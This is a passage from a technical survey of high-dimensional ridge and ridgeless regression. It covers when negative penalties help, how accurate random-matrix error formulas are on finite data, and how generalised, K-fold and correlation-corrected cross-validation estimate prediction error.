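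Their last experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They turned each image's 784 pixels into 2,000 random nonlinear features, trained on 64 images to predict the digit as a number from 0 to 9, and tested on 10,000 images. Over 100 random training sets, no positive penalty beat zero on average. The best raw penalty was about −80, or L = −1.25, when the average excluded 20 training sets in which the smallest eigenvalue of XX' was below 100. In those 20, the error became extremely large when the penalty came close to minus that eigenvalue. Over all 100 training sets, lowering the raw penalty from zero reduced the average error only until about −35. A negative penalty that works well on most training sets can therefore fail badly on others, so a user has to check the smallest eigenvalue of the actual data first.

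### Features that measure a few hidden variables

Kobak and colleagues chose the coefficients in their simulation so that the signal lies along a strong direction. Hastie and colleagues describe a mechanism that produces this alignment without such a choice. Suppose the response is a linear function of q hidden variables, and each of the p features is a linear combination of the same variables plus its own independent noise of variance 1. If the hidden part of each feature also has variance 1 and is spread evenly, then C has q eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/q, and the others equal 1. The best coefficient vector lies entirely in the q strong directions.

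The features never determine the hidden variables exactly. The part of the response that the features cannot predict acts as noise, with variance equal to a fraction q/(p + q) of the signal. Each added feature is another noisy measurement of the same hidden variables, so this fraction falls as p grows. Beyond p = n, the error of ridgeless regression falls steadily as features are added and is smallest in the limit of infinitely many. Hastie and colleagues compared ridgeless regression with several positive penalties and found that the ridgeless fit was best at large p/n.

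The table applies the formulas to 400 samples and 20 hidden variables, with a signal of variance 1 and no other noise in the response. It gives the total prediction error, and the search for the best penalty includes negative values.

| p/n | error, no penalty | best L | error at best L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.051 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.0081 | −2.1 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.0031 | −74 | 0.0008 |

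At p = 2n, a positive penalty still helps, because the missed part of the response is relatively large. At p = 100n, the hidden variables can be recovered almost perfectly from the features, and most of the remaining error comes from the shrinkage that the weak directions cause. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S is about 81 here, so a negative penalty has to be of that order, such as −74, to have much effect.

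### Why the direction of the signal matters

The sign of the best penalty depends on how the signal aligns with the strong directions, on the noise, and on whether p exceeds n.

When p is below n, the best penalty is never negative. Least squares then has no bias, and lowering L below zero adds bias and raises the variance. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves this in the proportional regime without assuming that the response is linear in the features. Kim and Oh report that negative adjustments can help in problems with more samples than features, but they measure the adjustment from a positive baseline penalty. Their result therefore shows that a penalty can be too large, and the total need not be below zero.

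When p exceeds n, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, give an exact condition for a two-level covariance. They take p = 2n, with half of the directions having variance c1 and the other half a smaller variance c2. If the whole signal lies in the strong half, a small positive penalty raises the error when

(r2/s2) × c1 c2 (√c1 − √c2) / (√c1 + √c2)^3 ≥ 1

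With c1 = 1 and c2 = 0.25, this requires r2 to be at least 27 times s2. As c2 approaches c1, the required signal grows without limit, because the difference between the directions the signal could align with disappears.

Wu and Xu (2020) prove in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that the best penalty is negative when the signal is perfectly aligned and there is no noise. In an example with imperfect alignment from *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, the coefficient vector is half the sum of the strongest and weakest eigenvectors. The best penalty can still be negative there when the noise variance is 0.01, but not when it is 1.

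If the signal has no preferred direction, the best penalty is again g s2/r2, which is positive, and the same paper proves that no negative penalty does better on average, at any n and p. Suppose the signal in the two-level example is spread evenly over all 10,100 directions, with r2 still 100. The excess error at L = 0 is again 1.19. A penalty of −0.03 now raises it to 1.42, whereas the same penalty lowered the error to 0.87 when the signal was in the strong directions. The best penalty is now 0.101, which gives an excess error of 1.12.

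Nobody knows the direction of the signal before seeing the responses. Kobak and colleagues argue that alignment is common in practice, because principal component regression, which predicts from only the highest-variance directions, works well on many data sets with p far above n. This evidence is indirect and does not measure how strong the alignment is in any particular data set.

A negative penalty is also only the best choice within ridge regression. Richards and colleagues point out that the best linear estimator for an aligned signal uses a separate positive penalty for each direction, larger where the signal is weaker, and does not fit the training data exactly. In the two-level example with the signal in the strong directions, a user who knew those 100 directions could drop the others and use ordinary ridge with a positive penalty, which would reduce the excess error from 0.87 to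 0.11.

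## How accurate the formulas are on finite data

The gap between the formulas and the actual prediction error for one training set depends on n, the penalty and the distribution of the features. The theorems give the rate at which the gap shrinks, but little information about its size at ordinary sample sizes. Most of the evidence about that size comes from exact calculations for special cases and from simulations.

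### What the theorems guarantee

The most general theorem of Cheng and Montanari bounds the relative error of each formula, with a probability close to 1. The bound depends on how the penalty compares with the effective penalty. Let k be the smaller of L/L* and 1 − L/L*. Apart from logarithms and an arbitrarily small loss in the power of n, the bound for the variance is proportional to

1/(n k^9.5)

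times the cube of a factor that grows like 1/L when L is small. If p exceeds n and the penalty is small, L* hardly changes with L, so halving L also halves k. The bound then grows by a factor of up to 2^12.5, or about 5,800. At L = 0 it is infinite. It also deteriorates at the other extreme, where the penalty dominates the fit and 1 − L/L* approaches zero.

In the proportional regime with a constant L, k stays away from zero. If the eigenvalues of C also stay between two positive constants, the relative error is at most of order (log n)^8/n for the variance and (log n)^8/√n for the bias, again with a small loss in the power. Cheng and Montanari describe the rates 1/n and 1/√n as optimal. Hastie and colleagues had proved only 1/√n for the variance and had suggested that this rate could not be improved.

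These bounds give a rate but not a usable margin of error. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, (log n)^8/n is about 5,000 at n = 1,000 and stays above 1 until around 200 billion samples.

The spread of the error across training sets can be calculated exactly for ridgeless regression with uncorrelated Gaussian features and p = 2n. The bias is the squared length of the part of b outside the span of the samples, and the bias divided by r2 follows a beta distribution. The noise affects the error through the inverse of XX', whose first two moments are known exactly. The table gives the standard deviation of each part of the error across training sets, as a percentage of its mean.

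| n | bias | variance (averaged over the noise) | noise part for a single draw of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 11% | 48% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 0.10% | 4.5% |

The values in the bias column fall like 1/√n and those in the variance column like 1/n, the same rates as in the theorem. The variance is a sum over all the eigenvalues of S, which repel each other. They are therefore spaced more evenly than independent draws, and the sum fluctuates less. The bias depends on the single direction b, so random variation in b's position relative to the samples doesn't average out.

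The last column matters to anyone with one data set, because Cheng and Montanari's theorem concerns the error averaged over the training noise. On a single training set, the part of the error that comes from the noise fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n. With s2 = r2 = 1, the limiting excess error is 1.5, and the excess error on a single training set typically differs from it by about a third at n = 20, by 10% at n = 200 and by 3% at n = 2,000.

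Averaged over many training sets, the bias equals its limit exactly, and the variance is n/(n − 1) times its limit, which is 5% too high at n = 20 and 0.5% too high at n = 200. A simulation that averages many repetitions can therefore agree with the formula far better than a single fit does.

### Zero penalty

The general bound fails at L = 0, so for p above n Cheng and Montanari compare the ridgeless fit with ridge at a small positive penalty. The gap between the formula and the ridgeless error is at most the sum of three terms: the formula's error at the small penalty, the change in the true error as the penalty goes to zero, and the change in the formula over the same range. A smaller penalty shrinks the last two terms but enlarges the bound on the first, and the penalty that best balances them gives a slow rate of convergence.

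In the proportional regime, with p/n away from 1 and independent light-tailed entries behind the features, they prove these relative errors:

| | variance | bias |
|---|---|---|
| p above n | n^(-1/14) | n^(-1/28) |
| p below n | n^(-1/5) | none, since both sides are zero |

With a million samples, n^(-1/14) is still 0.37 and n^(-1/28) is 0.61. Cheng and Montanari do not expect these exponents to be tight. The Gaussian example supports their view, because its ridgeless error converges at the rates 1/n and 1/√n.

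The guarantees are weaker still for infinitely many features with power-law eigenvalues. For ridgeless regression, the proved rate for the variance is n^(-1/15), and it requires L* to exceed the n-th eigenvalue of C by no more than a power of log n. For the bias, the method's error term is larger than the upper bound on the bias, so the result is not useful.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove a much better rate at zero penalty for features with many weak directions. Their result assumes that the features are scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of C is 1. If the directions beyond the n^2-th hold a fixed share of the total variance, the relative error of the formulas is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for every nonnegative penalty. The weak directions then act as a penalty themselves, so the proof still holds when the explicit penalty is zero.

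### Relative and absolute error

Hastie and colleagues bounded the absolute gap between the formula and the actual error. This additive guarantee is enough when the error settles at a positive constant, but it is useless when the error is small. In the previous section's example of benign overfitting, the excess error at n = 10,000 is 0.002. A guarantee of ±1/√n allows a gap of 0.01, five times the excess error, so it could not confirm that the error is that small.

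Cheng and Montanari's bounds are multiplicative, so they remain useful as the excess error goes to zero. For example, a 5% relative error on an excess error of 0.002 is 0.0001. Even in the proportional regime, this helps with the bias, which can be close to zero when the signal lies in strong directions, whereas the variance of a ridgeless fit in that regime has a positive lower bound.

Cheng and Montanari's guarantee for the bias requires the sum of b_j^2/c_j over the eigenvectors of C to be finite, so the squared coefficients must shrink faster than the feature variances. With eigenvalues 1/j^2, for example, the sum of j^2 b_j^2 must be finite. The variance of the signal x'b is finite under a far weaker condition, and Cheng and Montanari regard their stronger one as a product of the proof. Misiakiewicz and Saeed remove it, and their theorem covers every target with finite variance. When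 the features are well concentrated and the raw penalty is of order 1 or more, their formula for the whole prediction error, noise included, has a relative error of order 1/√n. This bound applies to the prediction error for the actual noise values, not its average over the noise, and the last column of the table above shows that no general rate faster than 1/√n is possible in that case.

### The extension to kernels

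In a kernel method, the features are functions of the inputs, and most of them do not behave like the features in earlier theorems. For example, products of many input coordinates occasionally take very large values. Misiakiewicz and Saeed split the list of features at some position m, which may depend on n, and impose a different condition on each part.

The first m features, which have the largest variances, must satisfy a weakened form of the condition that x'Ax stays close to its average. The remaining, weaker features may have heavy tails individually, but together they must make the samples nearly perpendicular, so that the n-by-n matrix of inner products is close to a multiple of the identity. Their part of the kernel matrix then acts as a raw penalty equal to their total variance. Apart from logarithms, the relative error in the theorem is the sum of a term that measures how well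 the first m features concentrate and the square root of n divided by the effective number of weak features.

They work this out for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and a kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs. If n is closest to the power d^q, the relative error is of order

√(d^(q−1)/n) + √(n/d^(q+1))

which is never worse than about d^(-1/4). With d = 24 that is 0.45, so the theorem by itself would allow errors of tens of per cent.

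### Simulations with known distributions

Misiakiewicz and Saeed simulated this case with d = 24, noise variance 0.1 and sample sizes n from 2 to 20,000. They fitted three kernels without a penalty and averaged the test error over 50 repetitions. The error curves have several peaks, which can occur when n is comparable with d, d^2 or d^3 and the fit begins to capture polynomials of the next degree. The formula closely matches the simulated averages throughout, including at very small n.

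Cheng and Montanari also ran simulations in settings where their theorems are weakest. They used Gaussian features, no penalty, and a signal spread equally over the 100 strongest directions. The eigenvalues follow a power law in one design and decay only slightly faster than 1/i in the other. For each n, they ran 20 independent trials and plotted the median and the 10% to 90% quantile range against the formulas. The trials concentrate around the predictions for both the bias and the variance, although no useful theorem covers the bias in this case. Cheng and Montanari conclude that the formulas are accurate in a wider range of problems than they can prove.

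Smaller problems also reproduce the proportional limits. Hastie and colleagues compared their curves with simulations at n = 200, and Dobriban and Wager tested ridge regression on problems as small as p = 16 and n = 20. The exact calculation above explains how a limit can look accurate at these sizes. Averaging over many fits removes most of the gap, but the error of a single fit at n = 20 can easily differ from the curve by a third.

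Dobriban and Wager also simulated a classifier, regularised discriminant analysis, whose limiting error depends on the same random matrix quantities. One design had 1,024 features with the tree-shaped correlations that arise between related populations in genetics. The other had 500 samples and feature variances spread like the quantiles of an exponential distribution. They set the class means so that a classifier with full knowledge would have a 1% error rate in both designs, and tested on 10,000 new samples. The formula tracked the simulated error in both. It also reproduced the much higher error in the exponential design, even though the two covariance matrices have a similar ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue.

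These experiments check the arithmetic and the speed of convergence, but not the assumptions, because the simulated features satisfy them by construction. They also don't establish a rate, since close agreement at a few hundred or thousand samples is consistent with many powers of n. A median over 20 trials also leaves out the worst outcomes, which can be very bad for ridgeless fits.

### Real images and fixed neural representations

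Misiakiewicz and Saeed repeated their test on the MNIST digits, using up to 20,000 training images. They fitted three standard kernels with no penalty, two of them Gaussian-shaped with different widths and the third describing a very wide five-layer neural network. The test error, averaged over 50 random training sets for each n, was again close to the formula. Nobody has verified that digit images satisfy the theorem's conditions, so this is evidence that the formula holds beyond them.

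The formula needs the eigenvalues of the kernel and the components of the target along its eigenvectors, which are unknown for real images. Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated them from 25,000 labelled images, more than the largest training set in the experiment. The test shows that the right covariance and signal determine the error on real data. It does not show that someone with only 500 images could have predicted the error from them, which would require a different method, generalised cross-validation. Misiakiewicz and Saeed cite earlier studies that found the same agreement for other real data sets and for kernels taken from trained neural networks.

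A closely related problem is to fit only the last layer of a neural network by ridge regression, with the inner layers fixed. Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, derive the error for any fixed map from inputs to features, provided that the features are well concentrated. The response is linear in the raw inputs, so the features may be unable to represent all of it. The formula for the prediction error has the same form as before, but D2 is computed from the covariance of the features. U is the mean squared difference between the true signal and the average fitted predictor, so it includes any part of the signal that the features cannot represent.

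Their experiments are narrower than this theory. They use linear echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with untrained random weights. These turn a time series into weighted sums of past inputs, with weights that decay exponentially into the past. The formula predicts no error peak at p = n, because only a few feature directions have appreciable variance. The simulated error has no peak there, whereas random projections of the same inputs produce a clear one. Echo state networks also predicted better than ridge on the raw inputs when samples were scarce and only recent inputs mattered, but worse when samples were plentiful.

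Moakher and colleagues report agreement based on plots, without a numerical measure, and they don't test any pretrained networks. They also give the best penalty for uncorrelated inputs as p/n multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio, but it should be p/n divided by that ratio.

### Non-Gaussian features

The proofs and most of the simulations use Gaussian or nearly Gaussian features, but real features often take two values or cluster in groups. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* separates two questions that people tend to merge under the word "universality". The first is whether the error is the same as for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance, and the second is whether the predictions x'w have a Gaussian distribution on new samples.

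*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* shows that, for ridge regression with a linear response, the limiting error depends on the features only through their mean and covariance, even if the features are not linear transformations of independent variables. The predictions need not be Gaussian. In a simulation with 50 samples and 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance gave the right squared error, although the histogram of the original predictions was visibly non-Gaussian.

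This works because the loss is squared. When the same simulation mixed in any amount of the absolute loss |y − x'w|, the Gaussian substitute gave the wrong error. Classification accuracy also depends on the whole distribution of the predictions. In a test on MNIST digits, a forecast that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the measured performance.

The general result rests on an unproved conjecture that extends a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices to other distributions. For features that are linear transformations of independent variables, the random matrix theorems in the earlier sections prove it. Both versions require that smooth functions of a sample fluctuate little, and some common data violate this.

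### Features whose length varies between samples

The derivation of L* requires x_i'Q_i x_i/n to be nearly the same for all samples. Cheng and Montanari assume an inequality that ensures this and leave other features as an open question. Misiakiewicz and Saeed point out that a condition of this kind is convenient for proofs and also necessary for the Marchenko–Pastur law. They also note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not settle at any sample size.

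A simple way to violate the condition is to let the samples differ in overall size, as word counts do when some documents are much longer than others. Let x_i = √t_i z_i, where z_i has uncorrelated Gaussian entries of variance 1 and t_i is an independent random number with mean 1. The covariance matrix is still the identity. But x_i'Q_i x_i/n is now close to t_i a, where a is the limit of tr(Q)/n, and the leave-one-out argument gives

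a = g / (L + average of t/(1 + t a))

When t is always 1, this reduces to the earlier equation for M, with a = gM. If the coefficients have no preferred direction, the best penalty is still L = g s2/r2, and the excess error at that penalty is s2 a. The function t/(1 + t a) is concave in t, so any variation in t lowers the function's average and raises the error.

With n = p and s2 = r2 = 1, the excess error is 0.618 when all samples have the same size. It is 0.668 when half the samples have t = 0.2 and half have t = 1.8. It is 0.910 in an extreme case where nine samples in ten have t = 0, so all their features are zero, and the rest have t = 10. All three problems have the same n, p, covariance, signal and noise, so a formula that uses only these quantities cannot be right for all of them. This is consistent with the universality result, whose assumptions exclude samples that differ so much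 in size.

Dividing each sample by its length removes the variation, but it changes the problem unless the response scales in the same way. Without this rescaling, the formula also needs the distribution of t. Dobriban and Wager cite a 2011 study by El Karoui and Kösters on how sensitive random matrix results are to this kind of geometry, and what follows for ridge regression.

If the features are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, C does not exist and the formulas are undefined. If the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, the Marchenko–Pastur law can still describe the bulk of the eigenvalues, but the theorems on prediction error that require about four moments no longer apply.

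### Rare large errors without a penalty

Even with ideal features, a formula for the typical error does not say how bad the error can get. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, calculate how often ridgeless regression does much worse than its limit. They take uncorrelated features and coefficients without a preferred direction. The excess error is then the bias, a fixed number, plus

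(s2/n) × sum of 1/d_i

over the nonzero eigenvalues d_i of S. A typical eigenvalue adds about s2/n to this, which is negligible. An eigenvalue as small as 1/n adds s2 on its own, so one eigenvalue out of thousands can ruin the prediction.

Geometry determines how often this happens. Suppose p is less than n. The quantity (1/n) × sum of 1/d_i equals the sum of 1/D_j^2 over the columns of X, where D_j is the distance from column j to the span of the other columns. That span leaves n − p + 1 directions free, and column j lies within a small distance h of it only if its components in all these directions are small, which has a probability proportional to h^(n−p+1). A noise part above x s2 requires h of about 1/√x. For p above n, the same argument applies to the rows. So for fixed n and p,

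probability that the noise part exceeds x s2 ≈ constant × x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2)

The errors follow a power law, so large ones are much more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. Zhu and Lu checked the power law by simulating 200,000 Gaussian matrices for each of four shapes, with the smaller dimension equal to 6.

| difference between n and p | predicted power | fitted power | fall in probability when x rises tenfold |
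|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.495 | 3-fold |
| 1 | −1 | −1.014 | 10-fold |
| 3 | −2 | −2.105 | 100-fold |
| 5 | −3 | −3.290 | 1,000-fold |

Features with Laplace or uniform distributions gave the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, nearly all the error came from the smallest eigenvalue. When n − p is 0 or 1, the average error is infinite, in agreement with the exact formula s2 p/(n − p − 1), so averaging more simulations never produces a stable number.

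In the proportional regime the aspect ratio stays away from 1 and the difference between n and p grows with n. The probability that the excess error exceeds its limit by any fixed amount then falls roughly like

exp(−½ |1 − g| n log n)

The exponent does not depend on the size of the excess, because a single eigenvalue near 1/n is enough for any of them.

For fixed positive L, Zhu and Lu prove that the probability of the error exceeding its limit by a fixed amount is at most exp(−c n^2) for some positive constant c. The penalty prevents any one eigenvalue from adding more than s2/(4Ln) to the variance, which is 0.0025 s2 when n = 1,000 and L = 0.1. A noticeable rise in the error would therefore require a large share of the eigenvalues to move together, which is far less likely than a single eigenvalue deviating. An error well below the limit also requires such a collective shift, so in ridgeless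 regression with Gaussian features, large deviations from the limit are mostly above it.

The penalty protects less if its raw value c stays fixed while n grows. With L = c/n, a single eigenvalue can add as much as s2/(4c) to the prediction error, which is a quarter of the noise variance when c = 1. With no penalty, this contribution has no upper limit.

When p exceeds n, any linear predictor that fits the training data exactly must also fit the noise, which determines the part of its error that lies in the span of the samples. Zhu and Lu use this to show that the same lower bound on the probability of large errors holds for all such predictors, whichever one an algorithm picks.

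How much this matters in practice depends on how far p is from n. With Gaussian features, 100 samples and 200 features, the chance that one eigenvalue adds as much as s2 is below 1 in 10^50, which is negligible. The risk matters for small problems and for those in which n and p differ by only a few, where the typical error of a ridgeless fit is already large. The theorems also assume independent entries with light tails and a smooth density, so they do not cover discrete features or the varying lengths described above.

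## Estimating the prediction error from the training data

The formulas in the earlier sections need the feature covariance, the coefficient vector and the noise variance, but a user normally has only X and y. If the samples are independent and similar in length, X and y are enough to estimate the prediction error closely and to choose a good penalty. If the samples are correlated, the usual estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

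### Why the training error is too low

The training error is the mean squared residual on the samples used for the fit, |y − Xw|^2/n. It is lower than the prediction error because the coefficients have adapted to the noise in those particular responses. In the proportional regime, the two errors are related by

training error ≈ (L/L*)^2 × prediction error

where L* is the effective penalty, which always exceeds L when L is positive. The table shows the case n = p with s2 = r2 = 1.

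| L | training error | (L/L*)^2 | prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 5.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.839 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 0.980 | 1.98 |

At L = 1 the training error is 0.618, well below the noise variance. Liu and Dobriban's separate formula for the limiting training error gives the same number. The training error keeps falling as L falls, so minimising it always leads to no penalty. With no penalty, the training error is exactly zero whenever p exceeds n, but the prediction error at p = 2n is 2.5.

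Least squares with p below n is a special case in which L/L* tends to 1 − g, so the training error is s2(1 − g) and the prediction error is s2/(1 − g). With 200 features and 1,000 samples, these are 0.8 s2 and 1.25 s2. Dividing the training error by 1 − g gives the textbook estimate of the noise variance, and dividing by 1 − g again gives the prediction error.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation and its shortcut

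Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one sample, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing response, and repeats this for every sample. The average squared error is an almost unbiased estimate of the prediction error, because the removed sample played no part in the fit and a model fitted to n − 1 samples predicts nearly as well as one fitted to n. This procedure normally takes n fits, but for ridge regression the same estimate can be computed from a single fit.

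Let H = X(X'X + nL I)^-1 X', the matrix that turns the responses into fitted values, and let h_i be its i-th diagonal entry. Let v_i be the prediction for sample i from the fit without it. Now replace y_i by v_i and fit all n samples again with the same raw penalty. The leave-one-out coefficients already minimise the loss on the other samples plus the penalty, and they match the altered response exactly, so they are still the solution. The new fitted value for sample i is therefore v_i. Because fitted values are linear in the responses, changing y_i to v_i moved that fitted value by h_i(y_i − v_i). So x_i'w − v_i = h_i(y_i − v_i), and rearranging gives

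y_i − v_i = (y_i − x_i'w) / (1 − h_i)

Each leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h_i.

This also explains the relation between training and prediction error. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, 1 − h_i equals 1/(1 + x_i'Q_i x_i/n), where Q_i is the inverse computed without sample i. In the derivation of the effective penalty, x_i'Q_i x_i/n was close to the same number a for every sample, and L* was L(1 + a). So every 1 − h_i is close to L/L*, and each residual is about L/L* times the error on that sample when it is left out of the fit. Squaring and averaging the residuals then gives a training error of about (L/L*)^2 times the prediction error.

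### Generalised cross-validation

If all the h_i are nearly equal, replacing each by their average changes little. The average is tr(H)/n, and tr(H) equals tr[S(S + L I)^-1], the effective degrees of freedom computed from the training features. The result is generalised cross-validation:

GCV = training error / (1 − tr(H)/n)^2

Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced generalized cross-validation for smoothing splines in 1978, and Gene Golub, Michael Heath and Wahba applied it to ridge regression in 1979. It does not require knowing C, b or s2.

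At zero penalty with p above n, GCV appears to be 0/0. The penalty cancels, however. Writing G = (XX'/n + L I)^-1, the residual vector is L G y and 1 − h_i is L G_ii, so

leave-one-out error for sample i = (G y)_i / G_ii

GCV = (|G y|^2/n) / (tr(G)/n)^2

Both expressions have a limit at L = 0 as long as XX' is invertible. Hastie and colleagues derived the leave-one-out version for ridgeless regression. The residuals shrink to zero in proportion to L, but the constants of proportionality can still be used to estimate the error on new samples. For uncorrelated features with p = 2n and s2 = r2 = 1, |G y|^2/n tends to 2.5 and tr(G)/n to 1, so GCV recovers the prediction error of 2.5 from a fit with no training error.

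GCV estimates the whole prediction error, including the noise, and the estimate fluctuates. For least squares with Gaussian noise, its standard deviation is √(2/(n − p)) of its mean, which is 5% for 1,000 samples and 200 features. The excess error is a fifth of the total in this case, so the standard deviation is a quarter of the excess error. When the excess error is tiny compared with the noise, as in benign overfitting, GCV can't measure it. Comparing penalties is easier, because much of the fluctuation comes from the noise in the same n responses and affects the estimates for all penalties alike.

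### Theorems on choosing the penalty

To justify choosing the penalty with the smallest GCV, which depends on the data, GCV must be close to the prediction error at all candidate penalties simultaneously, not just at one fixed penalty. If the two never differ by more than some amount, the prediction error at the chosen penalty is at most twice that amount above the smallest prediction error among the candidates.

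Hastie and colleagues proved that ridge regression tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation or GCV has the same limiting error as ridge at the best penalty, L = g s2/r2. They assumed uncorrelated features, coefficients with no preferred direction, and candidate penalties between two positive constants.

Their assumptions leave out the cases in which the best penalty is zero or negative. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, removed that restriction. They allow any coefficient vector of bounded length, any C with eigenvalues between two positive constants, and candidate penalties down to just above −(√g − 1)^2 times the smallest eigenvalue of C. They show that the difference between GCV and the prediction error goes to zero without computing the limit of either, so the theorem applies even if neither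 has a limit. The result holds for the training set at hand, not only on average over training sets.

In one example, Patil and colleagues used 6,000 samples and 12,000 features. The correlation between two features fell by a factor of four for each position separating them. They placed the signal along either the strongest or the weakest eigenvector of C. The best penalty has a different sign in the two cases, and GCV and leave-one-out followed the true error closely in both.

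For finite samples, Misiakiewicz and Saeed bound the relative gap between GCV and the prediction error, uniformly over all penalties from zero to a power of n. Their theorem covers kernels and infinitely many features, and has the same rates as their formula for the prediction error. When the largest eigenvalue of C is 1, the bound scales as the total variance of the weak directions to the power −6, so halving that variance multiplies the bound by 64.

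All three results assume that the response is linear in the features. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, drops this assumption for GCV if the features and noise satisfy the same assumptions as in Patil and colleagues, p/n does not tend to 1, and the mean squared difference between the true regression function and its best linear approximation goes to zero. The last condition is strong because it means that the model becomes linear in the limit. Shinkyu reports that Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, need no such condition but require slightly more than four finite moments of the response. The two theorems cover different cases. For example, if the response jumps by p with probability 1/p^3, the mean square of the jump is 1/p,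 which vanishes as Shinkyu requires, but its fourth moment is p, which is unbounded.

Shinkyu's simulations have 100 samples and between 10 and 4,000 features. They use Kobak and colleagues' design, in which all coefficients are equal and all features are equally correlated. In one version, the nonlinear part has a mean square of 1/log n, or 0.22 for n = 100, against a noise variance of 1. Ridge tuned by GCV predicted about as well as ridge with the best penalty, and considerably better than the lasso. The design favors ridge over the lasso, because none of the coefficients is zero.

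### Why K-fold cross-validation picks too large a penalty

Many users split the data into K parts, usually 5 or 10, and predict each part from a fit to the others. Each fit then has only (K − 1)/K of the samples, so its aspect ratio is g K/(K − 1) instead of g. This hardly matters in classical problems, but in the proportional regime the error depends on the aspect ratio, so the bias of the estimate doesn't shrink as the data grow.

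Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the samples, so when n = p it estimates the error of a problem with 1.25 features per sample. With s2 = r2 = 1, the smallest estimate over all penalties tends to 1.677, while the best prediction error on the full data is 1.618. Without a penalty, the estimate can be unbounded. For example, with 1,000 samples and 800 features, least squares has a prediction error of 5 s2, but each fold fits 800 coefficients to 800 samples, which is at the peak of double descent.

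K-fold cross-validation also gives a biased penalty. Liu and Dobriban assume that the features are uncorrelated and the coefficients have no preferred direction, which makes the best penalty proportional to the aspect ratio. Cross-validation therefore selects a penalty that is K/(K − 1) times too large, and they propose multiplying it by (K − 1)/K, or 0.8 for five folds, before refitting on all the data.

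Whether a user needs the correction depends on whether the loss sums or averages the squared errors. With a summed loss, as in scikit-learn's ridge regression, the best raw penalty is p s2/r2, which doesn't depend on the number of samples. Someone who tunes the raw penalty and keeps it for the final fit therefore needs no further correction.

The gain is usually small in either convention. In the example with n = p, a penalty of 1.25 instead of 1 raises the excess error from 0.618 to 0.622. Liu and Dobriban tested their correction with five folds on two real data sets. On 1,000 songs with 90 features, it lowered the test error by 0.00024, where the lowest possible error was 0.848. On 300 flights with 21 features, it lowered the error by 0.0022, where the lowest possible error was 0.135. They also saw no significant improvement in examples with p far above n.

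The factor also depends on the assumption about the coefficients. In the earlier two-level example with the signal in the strong directions, ten times as many samples lowered the best penalty only from 0.13 to about 0.095, so scaling the penalty in proportion to 1/n would make it too small. Leave-one-out and GCV avoid this problem because they use models fit to essentially all the samples.

### Samples of different lengths

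GCV assumes that all the h_i are close to each other. They are not if some samples are much longer than others. Take x_i = √t_i z_i as before, with uncorrelated Gaussian z_i and random t_i of mean 1. Then 1 − h_i is close to 1/(1 + t_i a). At the best penalty, the leave-one-out error for a sample has mean square s2(1 + t_i a), so the leave-one-out estimate averages to s2(1 + a), which is the true prediction error. GCV tends instead to

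s2 / (average of 1/(1 + t a))

and this is too low whenever t varies. With n = p, s2 = r2 = 1 and half the samples at t = 0.2 and half at t = 1.8, GCV gives 1.50 for a true prediction error of 1.67. When nine samples in ten have t = 0 and the rest have t = 10, it gives 1.10 for a true error of 1.91.

Leave-one-out remains correct in this calculation because it uses each sample's own h_i, but the estimate can be noisy. If the features follow a multivariate t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a common model for financial returns, the squared length of a sample has infinite variance and the average over samples converges slowly.

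### Correlated samples

In a time series, neighbouring samples resemble each other. Removing one of them doesn't remove its information from the training set, so leave-one-out no longer tests the predictor on an unseen sample. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, work out the consequences for Gaussian data. Let J be the n-by-n matrix of correlations between samples. The correlation multiplies the effective penalty by a factor of at least 1, so that

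L* = (factor from J) × L / (1 − D/n)

and the training error no longer equals (L/L*)^2 times the prediction error. If the noise has the same correlations as the features, the correct relation is

prediction error ≈ (L*/L) × D/(D − D_J) × training error

where D_J = tr[J^2 (J + k I)^-2] and k = nL/(L* D). For independent samples, D/(D − D_J) equals L*/L and the formula turns back into GCV. Atanasov and colleagues call the new estimator CorrGCV and prove that it is exact in the proportional limit.

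They show the size of the errors only in plots, but it can be calculated from their formulas in a simple case. The table below is for uncorrelated features, n = p, and s2 = r2 = L = 1. The correlation between samples is 0.8 for consecutive samples and decays geometrically as they get further apart. The table also includes an older correction by Altman, designed for correlated noise.

| noise | true prediction error | GCV | Altman | CorrGCV |
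|---|---|---|---|---|
| same correlations as the features | 1.77 | 0.59 | 2.68 | 1.77 |
| independent | 1.74 | 1.35 | 6.18 | 4.06 |

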